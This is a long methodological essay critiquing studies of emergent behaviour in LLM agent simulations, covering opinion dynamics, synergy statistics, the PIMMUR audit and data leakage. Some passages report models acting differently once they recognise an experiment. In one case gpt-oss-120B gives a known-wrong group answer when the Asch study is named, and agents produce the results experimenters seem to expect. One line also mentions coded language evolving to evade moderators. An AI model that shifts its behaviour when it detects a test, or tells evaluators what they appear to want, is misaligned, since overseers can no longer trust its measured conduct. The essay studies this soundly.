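The slope is the difference between the final averages divided by the difference between the starting averages. It equals 1 − κ, so for κ = 0.5 it is 37.5/75, or 0.5. Yang also reports the *bias*, the distance that the average moves, which is κ(p − m₀). In the middle row, the first group moves up by 22.5 points and the second moves down by 15. These movements partly cancel, so the bias averaged over both groups is less than 4 points, even though the model's view supplies half of the outcome. The bias alone is therefore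 an unreliable measure of the model's influence when the model's view lies near the middle of the groups' starting points.

The formula also implies that strong mutual influence can make a group's opinion depend more on the model's own view. If η is 0.1 and agents ignore one another, κ is 0.1. If γ is 0.8, the same weak pull produces a κ of 0.5, because agents keep passing it on to one another.

Yang applied the test to six claims with four models, using five repetitions each. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, groups of every model stayed within 1.5 points of their starting average, with slopes near 1. The models differed on the other two claims, which have settled answers. In another test, five models discussed numerical facts, with three repetitions each.

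| Model | Bias, "vaccines are harmful" | Bias, "the Earth is flat" | Slope, water on Earth's surface (71%) | Slope, water in the body (60%) | Slope, oxygen in the air (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −28.3 | −46.2 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | −26.6 | −46.1 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −6.5 | −18.4 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.4 | −0.2 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
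| Qwen3.7-Max | not tested | not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Testing numerical facts addresses a possible flaw in the flat-Earth result. The correct answer to the flat-Earth question is at the bottom of the scale, so opinions might collect at zero only because they cannot go lower. A numerical answer such as 71 lies inside the scale. Qwen groups that started at 15 rose to 71 and groups that started at 90 fell to it, which the edge of the scale cannot explain.

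Claude's flat-Earth groups fit the formula well. When Claude was asked alone, it rated the claim at about 2, and the groups started at about 48 on average. With κ close to 1, the expected bias is 2 − 48 = −46, and the measured bias was −46.2.

Yang labels each result as either real averaging or an artifact of the model, but several are a mixture of the two. If the models' own view of the vaccine claim is close to 0, as Yang's separate check suggests, and these groups also started at about 48, Claude's κ is roughly 0.6 and DeepSeek's is 0.14. Real averaging can also produce a poor answer, as when Gemini groups settled on the average of their starting opinions about whether the Earth is flat.

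The samples are small, with six to ten agents in a group and few rounds of discussion. Three repetitions are enough to distinguish a slope of 0.00 from one of 1.01 when each barely varies, but too few for GPT-5.5 on water in the body, where the slope of 0.72 had a standard deviation of 0.36. The 95 per cent interval for that slope runs from about −0.2 to 1.6, which is compatible with both pure averaging and complete domination by the model.

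Another problem is that an intermediate slope, such as 0.7, may mean only that the discussion ended early. The formula assumes that agents keep returning to their starting opinions, but Yang found that Claude and GPT-5.5 agents, when they moved, stayed close to their most recent opinion and gave their first one almost no weight. If so, even a weak pull toward the model's view will eventually bring the whole group to it. If the pull closes a tenth of the remaining distance each round, the slope is 0.66 after four rounds and 0.12 after twenty.

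Neither a slope of 1 nor a slope of 0 proves whether agents influenced one another. Agents that ignore one another and keep their opinions also produce a slope of 1 with no bias, so researchers have to check that the spread of opinions within the group shrank. A slope of 0 can occur even when single agents did not hold the group's final view beforehand, as the collective bias of the Llama 3.1 groups shows. If the group finishes where agents in an isolated baseline do, the model's own view is enough to explain the result, but if it finishes somewhere else, interaction probably contributed.

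Researchers can also check whether a group's opinions move outside their starting range, which averaging alone cannot cause. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports this in some model families, where agents' support for the correct answer moves beyond any member's starting level.

### An earlier consensus, tested again

Yang presents the results as a correction of *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, ten GPT-3.5 agents had personas and starting opinions from −2 to 2. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and reported its view. The topics included global warming, the 9/11 attacks and the colour of the sky. Groups moved towards the truth on average, reaching −1.33 when the claim was false and 0.52 when it was true. Chuang and colleagues attributed this to an inherent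 bias in the model towards accurate information.

They already had good evidence for that explanation, because agents that never interacted and only reported their opinion ten times drifted the same way. Yang objects that they treated two mechanisms as one. In Yang's account, groups average their opinions on debatable claims, agents move toward the model's own view on settled facts, and the balance between the two depends on the model.

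The objection is partly fair. All 15 of the original topics had known answers, so the experiment could not show what happens on debatable ones, a limitation Chuang and colleagues acknowledge. They found similar trends with GPT-4 and Vicuna, but Yang's Gemini groups show that the bias is not universal. However, Yang used new models, new claims and a numerical scale, and did not reanalyse the original data. The new results limit how far the original conclusion extends but do not show that it was wrong about GPT-3.5.

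The original experiment also included a version of the initial-condition test. When all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, they moved from +2 to −1.3. When all ten began by strongly denying that global warming is real, they moved from −2 to −1.2. If the model's own view is at the correct end of the scale, κ is about 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Both claims concern the same fact, so the wording had a large effect on how much of their starting opinion the agents kept.

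### Synergy

These tests suit groups that come to agree, but agreement is the wrong measure when agents coordinate by doing different things. Riedl looks for *synergy*, which is information that several agents carry jointly but none carries alone.

*Mutual information*, I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and the outcome is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict the outcome, but seeing both determines it, so there is one bit of *synergy*. If both agents instead report the same coin toss, and the outcome is how that coin landed, either report is enough to know it, so the bit is *redundant*. Information that only one agent has is *unique*.

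*Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two sources carry about an outcome into these parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Researchers can calculate I(X₁,X₂;Y), I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y) from data. The information from each source alone is its unique part plus the redundant part. This gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers need an extra rule for redundancy to calculate synergy. One common rule sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y).

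Riedl uses this in a pairwise test. For each pair of agents, the sources are their current actions, the outcome is their next pair of actions, and the group's score is the median synergy over all pairs. A second test, the *macro criterion*, uses a quantity V that describes the whole group:

S = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁)

The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its next one. The sum adds up how well each agent individually predicts that next state. A positive score means that the whole contains predictive information beyond this sum. A negative score is harder to interpret because the formula counts shared information repeatedly. If ten agents each carry the same 0.2 bits, the formula subtracts 2 bits for only 0.2 bits of information, which can hide real synergy.

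Riedl compares each group with shuffled copies of its own data to find out which scores chance could produce. The data fit in a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. A row shuffle reassigns the actions within each round to different agents. This leaves the group's total in each round unchanged but destroys any stable roles, such as one agent always guessing high.

A column shuffle rearranges the rounds. Riedl mainly describes this as shifting agents' histories in time, which keeps each agent's own sequence but destroys its alignment with the others. The appendix instead describes moving short blocks of rounds for all agents together, which keeps the agents aligned within each block but destroys longer sequences, including any gradual approach to a target. Only the first version specifically removes coordination between agents.

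### The guessing game

In Riedl's game, each of ten agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know how many agents are playing or what the others picked. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all reason alike get stuck when they need to choose different numbers. Suppose ten agents must pick numbers that add up to 237. If they all pick 23, the total is 230, and if they all then pick 24, it is 240. They could succeed with seven agents on 24 and three on 23, but no agent can assign the numbers. In 7,150 preliminary runs, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent. A higher temperature improved the odds, probably because random variation stops identical agents from all making the same change at once.

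The main experiment used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly halving the range. The second added a persona for each agent. The third added personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts.

With the third prompt, but not the other two, the current guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error better than in the shuffled data (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Agents also differed more consistently from one another when they had personas, and most consistently with the third prompt. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. But the third prompt also told each agent to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so the complementary behaviour was at least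 partly instructed.

Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, using 100 groups per prompt. Llama 8B never solved the game in more than 14 per cent of runs, while the other three solved it in 51 to 75 per cent, depending on the prompt. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles about what the others were doing, so Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. Most versions of the tests detected synergy in the stronger models, though not with every prompt.

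### Few significant groups, an overwhelming total

Under the macro criterion, about 3.5 per cent of the GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5 per cent expected by chance. But when Riedl pooled the p-values of all 600 groups, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both can be true, because the pooled test combines the p-values from every group, so weak evidence across many groups can add up to a significant result. *Fisher's method* calculates −2 Σ ln p. If no group has an effect, each group adds 2 to this sum on average, giving about 1,200 for 600 groups, with a standard deviation of 49. If every group instead had a p-value of 0.25, no single group would be significant, but the sum would be 1,664 and the pooled p-value about 10⁻¹⁷.

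The pooled result therefore supports the claim that the groups' scores, taken together, differ from those of the shuffled copies. It does not identify any particular group as emergent, so it gives no statistical support for quoting one group's dialogue as an example of synergy. The pooled p-value also does not measure the size of the effect. After Riedl removed time trends and subtracted the typical score of the shuffled copies, the median score was only 0.073, on a measure whose uncorrected value cannot exceed 1 bit. More than a quarter of the groups had negative scores.

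If every group had a small real effect of equal size, more than 5 per cent of groups should have p-values below 0.05. The observed share is lower, which suggests that the shuffled copies also differ from real groups in some other way. For instance, guesses that gradually approach a target have a trend, which shuffling the rounds destroys. With 600 groups, the pooled test can detect even a slight mismatch of this kind.

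The results for Llama 8B suggest the same conclusion. Individually, 3.3 per cent of the groups were significant, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1.000. If the shuffled copies were a fair comparison for groups without synergy, a pooled value that close to 1 would be as surprising as one close to 0. It means scores were systematically lower than in the shuffled data, perhaps because Llama 8B agents mostly moved together and the criterion subtracts shared information repeatedly.

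Riedl's pairwise test gave stronger results for individual groups, with 32 per cent significant. The share was higher in the plain condition (37 per cent) than with the prompt about other agents (18 per cent). Riedl also simulated simple agents that always halve the range, as a further comparison. These agents follow the shared feedback without adapting to one another, so subtracting their behaviour should leave only what feedback cannot explain. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, changing the comparison reversed the findings.

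| Prompt | p-value after removing time trends | p-value after subtracting the range-halving agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl prefers the second comparison as the stricter one. This is reasonable because all agents receive the same feedback and can appear coordinated merely by reacting to it. But that comparison supports synergy only when agents were told to complement one another, and even that result would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three prompts.

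### Should every claim of emergence rest on synergy?

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026), Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They argue that "emergent" now has so many meanings that researchers cannot compare their claims or even properly disagree. A common measure, they say, would make the claims falsifiable and would apply equally to parts of a model, groups of agents, and teams of people and machines.

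The proposal would improve on a collection of striking excerpts, but it has serious practical difficulties, most of which Riedl and Rosas acknowledge.

Short runs inflate estimates of information. With two levels for each guess, the pairwise test sorts the data into 16 combinations of present and future actions. In a run with 20 transitions, two random agents will appear to carry roughly 0.3 bits about their own future. Subtracting the score of shuffled copies helps, but the correction can be much larger than the measurement. Some of Riedl's corrected macro scores reach 4.9, although the uncorrected score cannot exceed 1, so at least 3.9 of that comes from the correction. Successful groups also stop early, so the groups that coordinated best provide the least data.

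Researchers have to choose a macro signal, a measure that describes the group as a whole. In the guessing game, the distance from the target is an obvious choice. In a simulated town, it could be the average wealth, the number of laws or the tone of conversation, and each may give a different result. Riedl and Rosas accept that theory does not determine the macro signal, the time step or what counts as a part. They recommend justifying each choice and testing alternatives. If researchers try many macro signals and report only the one that shows synergy, the problem of multiple outcomes recurs.

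Experts also disagree about how to define redundancy, and the definition determines the amount of synergy. Suppose an alarm sounds only if two independent switches are both on, and each is on half the time. Together the switches carry 0.811 bits of information about the alarm, and each alone carries 0.311. If redundancy is defined as the smaller of the two individual values, 0.311 bits are redundant and 0.5 are synergistic. Riedl and Rosas work through another definition in their appendix, in which synergy is the information someone could reveal about the alarm without disclosing anything about either switch. That definition gives 0.311 bits of synergy. No measure is best for every purpose, because some of the properties researchers want from one are incompatible.

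Synergy may also serve no function. In Riedl's experiment, neither synergy nor redundancy by itself predicted whether a group solved the game. Success was more likely when both were high (p = 0.014), but the estimated benefit of the third prompt through synergy was only 0.034, with an interval that just included zero. Llama 8B groups showed significant pairwise synergy in the pooled test but still failed most of the time. Requiring the information to concern a relevant outcome is meant to exclude useless synergy, but synergy can be informative about an outcome without improving it. Patterns in the records also do not establish a cause, so Riedl and Rosas recommend randomising the supposed source of the synergy, such as the prompt.

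The biggest objection to a definition that requires synergy is that it would exclude conventions, one of the best-supported examples of emergent order among LLM agents. Once a naming-game group has settled on M, every agent plays M in every round, so nothing varies and there is no information to decompose. Comparing groups of Claude agents that settled on M with groups that settled on Q does not help, because any one agent's letter then reveals everyone else's in its group, which makes all the information redundant and none of it synergistic. There may be some synergy while the letters are still competing, but the finished convention has none. It seems better to reserve measures of synergy for claims that agents have divided a task between them, and to test a convention by comparing agents that meet with agents that do not.

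## Prompts that already contain the result

A comparison with isolated agents can show that interaction mattered, but not that the agents came up with the result themselves. In Riedl's guessing game, for example, the agents that complemented one another had been prompted to do so. Psychologists have dealt with the same problem in experiments on people since the 1950s.

### Demand characteristics

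*Demand characteristics* are cues that let participants work out what an experimenter expects and behave accordingly. The psychiatrist Martin Orne showed how strong the effect can be in a 1959 study of hypnosis. He gave some students a demonstration in which hypnotised people's dominant hand went rigid, and presented this invented symptom as typical. When these students were later hypnotised, several developed a rigid dominant hand without being asked to do anything with their hands, while students who had watched an ordinary demonstration did not. The first group had learned how a hypnotised person was supposed to behave.

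People may also act differently because they know somebody is watching (the *Hawthorne effect*) or because they want to make a good impression (*social desirability bias*). Language models have counterparts to all of these effects, and prompts add a cruder one. Developers train models to follow instructions, so an experimenter can get the expected result by asking for it. In a 2024 simulation of fake news by Liu and colleagues, the prompt explained that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and told the agent to "demonstrate a similar tendency".

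Other prompts make the expected result obvious without instructing agents to produce it. Cisneros-Velarde studied whether three agents would sort themselves into friends and enemies as a well-known theory predicts. Each agent was told who liked whom and asked whether its opinion of another agent would now be positive or negative. This question closely resembles a textbook exercise on the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Fixing the problem would require a different experimental design, since there is no single sentence to delete as there is in Liu's prompt.

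### What changes when a model knows the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested the effect of naming an experiment in the prompt. One task was based on Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people judge the length of lines after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the actors. In Bose's version, a model read the wrong answers of five scripted participants before giving its own answer. Some prompts described the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, while others presented it as routine.

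None of the three models tested conformed on the textbook version of the task when the prompt left out the name. When the name was included, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3 per cent of 120 trials, often stating the correct length and then giving the group's answer instead. The two Llama models hardly changed. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, gpt-oss-120B still conformed in 39.2 per cent of the trials that included the name.

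The name may have influenced the model because it identified a famous experiment, or because it contained the word "conformity", which the model could have read as an instruction. Giving the model the name of the wrong experiment, such as one on anchoring, would help separate these explanations. Bose proposes this test but has not run it.

The effect of naming the experiment varied. In framing experiments, people tend to prefer a sure outcome when a choice is described as a gain and a gamble when it is described as a loss. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option 99.4 per cent of the time for gains and 37.5 per cent for losses. Without the name, the two rates differed by only two percentage points. But the model never showed a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, whether or not the prompt named it. Apart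 from the Asch task, these results come from one model, so they show that awareness of the experiment can matter but do not provide a general correction for it.

Naming an experiment in the prompt can also change which answers reach the analysis, because it changes how often the model refuses. In one task, the model had to divide points between members of arbitrary groups. Naming the study raised refusals from 14.4 to 23.8 per cent when the groups had the names used in the original human experiments, but lowered them from 19.4 to 10.0 per cent when the groups were plainly fictional. Anyone who compared only the completed answers would therefore be comparing samples that had been filtered differently.

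Personas can also contain the result. In a test of reciprocity, a scripted participant either did or did not do the agent a favour before asking for something costly. Agents with warm, cooperative personas agreed every time, and agents with sceptical, independent-minded personas almost never did. The favour made no difference to either group, and Bose points out that such an experiment measures the effect of the persona.

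### The six principles

*The PIMMUR Principles* gives six conditions for a credible simulation of human society. Their initials spell PIMMUR.

| Principle | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, preferences or ways of thinking | Every agent is a copy of one model with the same prompt |
| Interaction | Agents affect one another through messages or a shared environment | The experimenter tells a single agent that ten others chose A |
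| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of earlier events | Each agent paraphrases one message with no past to draw on |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts contain only what agents need to perceive, act and communicate | The prompt asks for confirmation bias |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot infer the hypothesis, the design or how researchers will judge the result | The prompt closely follows a famous experiment |
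| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data about real people | The only comparison is with a simplified mathematical model |

Profile and Minimal-Control can conflict. Researchers usually make copies of a model differ by giving them personas, and the audit's instructions for detecting steering explicitly allow personality traits. That exemption seems too generous given Bose's results. Describing an agent as "comfortable disagreeing with others" adds variety to a simulated town, but in a study of conformity it amounts to an instruction. Whether a trait steers the result depends on how closely it describes the behaviour the researchers are measuring.

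Meeting all six conditions is also not enough to establish a finding, because they do not require repeated runs, baselines or reliable coding of what agents say. In an earlier version of the paper, only four of 32 papers were judged to meet all six, and one of the four was Generative Agents, whose evidence came from a single run.

### The audit

For the September 2026 version, the team preregistered its plan, reviewed 576 simulation studies in 350 papers, and found that 91.1 per cent of the studies failed at least one principle. There are six principles, so the figure can be this high even if studies pass each one most of the time. If studies passed each principle 67 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 91 per cent would fail at least one.

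Missing information probably makes the studies look better than they are. The team excluded papers that provided neither prompts nor a link to code. Some of the remaining links led to empty repositories, and some papers printed only part of a prompt. The team left the resulting unknown values out of its percentages, so it treats every reported compliance rate as an upper limit.

The panel of language models judged that 50.6 per cent of prompts steered agents towards the expected result. Its agreement with people was moderate at best, so the true share could be noticeably different. In the test of awareness, models recognised the experiment in 65.2 per cent of cases. Earlier models recognised it in 50.8 per cent, but they read a different set of papers, so the increase does not show how much recognition improved in the newer models.

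The awareness test probably also overstates the problem. It gives a model the original instructions, tells it to forget them, and asks it to name the social phenomenon that the user is "studying on you". This wording reveals that there is an experiment, and a model may answer correctly without having thought about it during the simulation. In the version of Bose's Asch task that didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never conformed, though it could presumably have identified such a famous experiment if asked. Running the same simulation with and without the name, as Bose did, is a better way to measure the effect of awareness.

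### Studies of norms, institutions and culture

The audit places 27 of its 576 studies in a separate category for the emergence of norms, institutions and culture. They cover games with punishment, the spread of dress codes at work, collaborative law-making, Hobbesian social contracts and coded language that evolves to evade moderators. The category also includes simulations of American presidential elections, which add up individual choices and usually have little to do with norms. A different category contains 13 studies of how agents respond to existing norms.

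Together, these 40 studies make up only 7 per cent of the audit. The overall percentages mainly describe research on opinions, games and conversations, and may not hold for norms. A percentage based on 27 studies is also imprecise. If half of them failed a principle, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way.

The ratings of individual papers are more informative. The team developed its principles in a pilot review that included three well-known studies of conventions or norms. Two human annotators rated five of the principles, and language models rated Unawareness.

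| Study | Profile | Interaction | Memory | Minimal-Control | Unawareness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game (Ashery and colleagues) | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Punishing those who do not punish (Horiguchi and colleagues) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Norms in a simulated town (Ren and colleagues) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The naming game was the only one of the three to pass Minimal-Control. This seems right, because its prompt rewards matching one partner and does not ask for agreement across the group. Horiguchi's prompts, by contrast, gave agents levels of boldness and vengefulness, which are closely related to the cheating and punishment that the experiment measured. A useful test for steering is therefore whether the instructions mention the group-wide outcome that the researchers later call emergent.

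### Five experiments run again

To test whether violations change results, the team repeated five published experiments with their original prompts and then with new designs. It screened the new prompts with GPT-4o and discarded any in which the model recognised the theory or found explicit directions. Passing this screen shows only that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did not detect either problem.

| Experiment | Original design | New design | Size |
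|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Agents told to show confirmation bias | Instruction removed | 30 agents, 18 runs per condition |
| Social balance | Agents told who likes whom | Agents talk and infer it | 3 agents, 640 runs per condition |
| Telephone game | Agents told to be as accurate as possible | Instruction removed | 15 agents, 100 chains per condition |
| Herding | Agent reads a list of others' answers | Agent talks to others | 2,152 questions |
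| Network growth | Newcomers see how many friends each agent has | Newcomers talk to everyone first | 300 agents, 5 runs |

**Fake news.** Two of the 30 agents started out believing a false story, and in each of 20 rounds every agent talked to three others. When the prompt asked for confirmation bias, 56.1 per cent of agents (about 17) believed the story at the end, compared with 32.8 per cent (about ten) without that instruction. This is the clearest of the five comparisons because the team removed one sentence and kept everything else the same. The story still spread without the instruction, from two agents to about ten.

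The statistics reported for this comparison are inconsistent. The paper gives t(17) = 4.35 and p = 0.011, where t measures the difference relative to its uncertainty and 17 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Those values of t and the degrees of freedom imply p of about 0.0004. The methods section describes an unpaired test of 18 runs against 18, which has 34 degrees of freedom. Running that test on the reported averages and spreads gives t of about 2.7 and p of about 0.011. The reported p-value therefore seems to come from the unpaired test, and the 17 degrees of freedom from a paired one. A further test with rephrased prompts has the same mismatch. The difference is significant under either test, so the error does not overturn the result.

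The choice of stories is a more serious limitation. The 18 runs consist of three runs for each of six stories, and some stories are much easier to reject than others. According to the earlier version of the paper, nearly every run with a natural-science story, such as one about hurricanes crossing the equator, ended within five rounds with every agent disbelieving the story. If each story counts as one observation, there are six differences, each of which could be positive or negative by chance. That gives 64 possible combinations of signs, so even if all six differences had the same sign, the p-value could not fall below 2/64, or about 0.03.

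The result also provides little evidence about confirmation bias itself. Under the prompt's own definition, an agent shows that bias if it rejects a false story because the story contradicts what it already believes. Counting believers cannot distinguish such agents from open-minded ones that rejected the story for lack of evidence.

**Social balance.** Cisneros-Velarde tested a theory in which three individuals are balanced if they all like one another or if two friends dislike the third. The rerun also counted three mutual enemies as balanced. Each of three Llama 3 agents had a positive or negative opinion of each of the other two, which gives 64 possible starting states, and the team ran each state ten times. The share of balanced groups fell from 61 per cent with the original design to 34 per cent with the new one. An earlier version of the paper gave the second figure as 10.9 per cent,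 which suggests that this figure depends heavily on details of the design or the scoring.

The team made several changes at once. It gave the agents personalities, had them talk to one another, stopped telling them about the third relationship and measured opinions differently. Originally, an agent answered "positive" or "negative". In the new version, it described the other agents in its own words, and a program classified each description as positive or negative by scoring the emotional tone of its words.

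That last change could account for the whole difference. Suppose a group counts as balanced only if all six opinions fit the pattern, and the program misreads one opinion in ten. It would read all six correctly only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶), and a true rate of 61 per cent would be measured as roughly a third. The team could check this by having people classify a sample of the descriptions, or by also asking the new agents for a one-word answer.

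The paper also gives no chance level, which is needed to interpret these rates. If both members of a pair must hold the same opinion of each other, only five of the 64 possible states are balanced, or 7.8 per cent, and a rate of 34 per cent would be strong evidence that the agents still tend towards balance. But if the scoring treats each pair as either friendly or hostile, five of eight states are balanced, or 62.5 per cent, so even the original 61 per cent was no better than chance.

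In the **telephone game**, 15 GPT-3.5 agents passed a message along a chain. Under the original prompt, each agent had to relay the message in its own words "as accurately as possible". The team removed that phrase in one condition and changed it to "as inaccurately as possible" in another, then measured how similar each message remained to the first. The earlier version of the paper reported more distortion in both conditions than with the original prompt, and concluded that models corrupt messages more than the original study had suggested.

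The September version reports a coefficient of 0.011 as significant and a larger one, 0.044, as no difference. These results can be consistent if 0.044 is the difference between conditions at the start of a chain and 0.011 is the difference in how much messages change per step. The statistical model has a term for each. Over 14 steps, an effect of 0.011 per step would add up to about 0.15, much more than 0.044.

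A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that two conditions are equal, because the data may be too imprecise to detect a difference that matters. To claim equality, the team would have to decide in advance what range of differences is negligible and show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within it. The team also treats the 100 chains in each condition as independent, although they start from only 20 texts, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

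The original instruction was probably not a fault, because people who relay a message usually try to get it right, and asking agents to do so defines their task. The original result can hold for agents that aim for accuracy even if the rerun's result holds for agents without that aim. Every version of the prompt also kept the phrase "in your own words", which itself encourages changes.

**Herding.** Cho and colleagues had shown a model a question with other agents' answers and recorded whether it changed its own. In the rerun, a GPT-4o-mini agent instead talked for four turns with agents instructed to favour a particular answer. According to the earlier version of the paper, it was substantially less likely to follow the other agents in this setup. The team attributes this partly to the agent being unaware of the experiment.

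The design cannot support that explanation, because the new version changed the form of the interaction as well as how recognisable it was. Yang's measurements showed that switching from numbers to written arguments can greatly change how strongly an agent responds. The agents arguing for a wrong answer may also have been unconvincing.

The regression described in the methods has terms for the agent's initial confidence, the social pressure it perceived and the combination of the two, but none for whether the design was original or new. It can therefore show what makes an agent change its answer, but not whether the designs differ. The average also mostly reflects questions from a test of everyday social intuition, which supplied 1,954 of the 2,152. The other 198 came from a test of difficult science.

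**Network growth.** De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia had agents join a social network one at a time. Each newcomer saw how many friends the existing members had and chose some of them as friends. A few members became very popular while most had few friends, as in many real networks. In the rerun, newcomers could not see friend counts. They talked to every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and then chose three as friends. Friend counts were still broadly distributed, so this result does not depend on telling agents who is already popular.

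The shape of the distribution is less certain. The earlier version of the paper fitted a straight line to a graph with logarithmic scales, as a check for a power law, and found a better fit than in the original design (R² of 0.93 against 0.56). Such a line can fit well even if the data do not follow a power law. The September version uses a more suitable test and keeps the power law unless the test rejects it. Each network has 300 agents and the test includes only the more popular ones, so failure to reject the power law is weak evidence for it.

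A random baseline would also help, because early members have more opportunities to make friends. If every newcomer chose three members at random, the fourth agent to join would gain about 13 friends from later arrivals, while the last would have only the three it chose. Some inequality would therefore appear even if agents had no preferences. The rerun shows that the broad distribution remains without visible popularity, but this comparison is needed to show how much the agents' conversations contributed.

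The reruns are good evidence that prompts and design can change a published result, but much weaker evidence about which principle was responsible. The reruns used models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, while the awareness test used much newer ones, so a 2026 model's ability to recognise an experiment does not show that recognition influenced an older model's behaviour.

### When the claim is about AI agents

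The main objection to the principles is that what counts as a fault in a model of human society may be a real property of an AI society. Many deployed systems consist of near-identical agents with extensive knowledge of social science. Removing these features would make a simulation more like a human community but less like the system an operator intends to run. *The PIMMUR Principles* itself separates the conditions for claims about people from those for claims about AI agents alone.

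People tend to overestimate how many others share their views. In one of Bose's failed experiments, Bose asked agents for their own preference and for the percentage of others who would agree, then compared the estimates with the answers of other copies of the same model. The agents underestimated agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points. Bose treats this as a measurement artifact because the copies were far more alike than any human population. That is right if the experiment is meant to describe people, but the result is still useful to an operator running many copies of this model, because each copy may underestimate how similarly the others will behave.

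**Realism** is therefore unnecessary for a claim about AI agents alone, and a mathematical model can be a good null model for it. **Profile** is also no longer a general requirement. The agents in a test should be as varied or uniform as those in the system the claim is about. If they are all copies of one another, a baseline of isolated agents is essential.

**Unawareness** is harder to dismiss. An agent in a real market may recognise a bank run and act on what it has read about bank runs, so a prompt designed to hide the similarity could give a misleading picture of its behaviour. But an agent may also recognise an experiment, such as a replication of Asch's conformity study, and produce the result it thinks the experimenter wants. It would probably behave differently in deployment, where the prompt would not describe such an experiment. Researchers who make claims about AI agents can therefore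 let the agents understand the situation, but should check that signs of a test do not change the agents' behaviour.

**Interaction** still applies in full, because a pattern that one agent produces from a list of invented participants did not emerge from a group. **Memory** applies when the claim is that past events influence later behaviour, but the record of those events can be kept outside the agents, such as in a shared document or a list of past prices.

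**Minimal-Control** applies to any claim that order emerged. An operator may have good reasons to tell agents to cooperate, and the resulting cooperation would be real and possibly valuable, but the agents would still be following an instruction. Researchers can study how well such instructions work. To call a norm emergent, however, they have to show that it appears when nobody asks for it.

In the pilot review, the naming game passed these last three principles but failed Profile, Realism and Unawareness. The failures on Profile and Realism do not weaken the claim that LLM agents form conventions, because that claim does not depend on the agents resembling people. The failure on Unawareness matters more, because a model that can identify the naming game may also be able to predict how it usually ends.

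## Whether the model already knows the result

Researchers have published work on the naming game since the 1990s, and language models learn from large amounts of published text. A model may therefore have read how the game usually ends. *Data leakage* is a model's exposure in training to the test, or to the results, that an experiment sets out to discover. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that leakage could explain the conventions that Ashery and colleagues observed. Their argument has four steps:

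1. The model recognises from the prompt that this is a coordination game.
2. It knows from its training that the best move after a success is to repeat it.
3. It knows that such games converge on a shared choice.
4. Agents with this knowledge would converge anyway, so their convergence is no evidence that a convention emerged among them.

Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same observations. Collecting more of those observations cannot decide between them. Barrie and Törnberg consider recall the likelier explanation, but their argument only requires that recall fits the data equally well. Answering their argument requires an observation that recall would not predict.

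### Asking the models

Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked each model three questions, ten times each: whether the setup resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 coded each answer for whether it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a success and predicted a unique global equilibrium. It also quoted a passage to justify each code, and Barrie and Törnberg checked the codes by hand against these passages. Most models did well on all three questions, though less well on predicting convergence.

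This is good evidence that models can recognise the game when asked, but weaker evidence that they recognise it while playing. The field-wide recognition test in *The PIMMUR Principles* has the same problem. Barrie and Törnberg also tested only one of the original study's models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Their Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a later version than the one in the original study.

The question about convergence is the least convincing, because asking *how* the game will converge assumes that it will. The answers also may not be about groups. GPT-4.1 predicted that two players would search for a common choice and then stay with it. All the models that Flint Ashery and colleagues questioned for their reply interpreted the prompt as a two-player game, though the most capable ones added that in a population the best strategy would depend on how everyone's choices developed.

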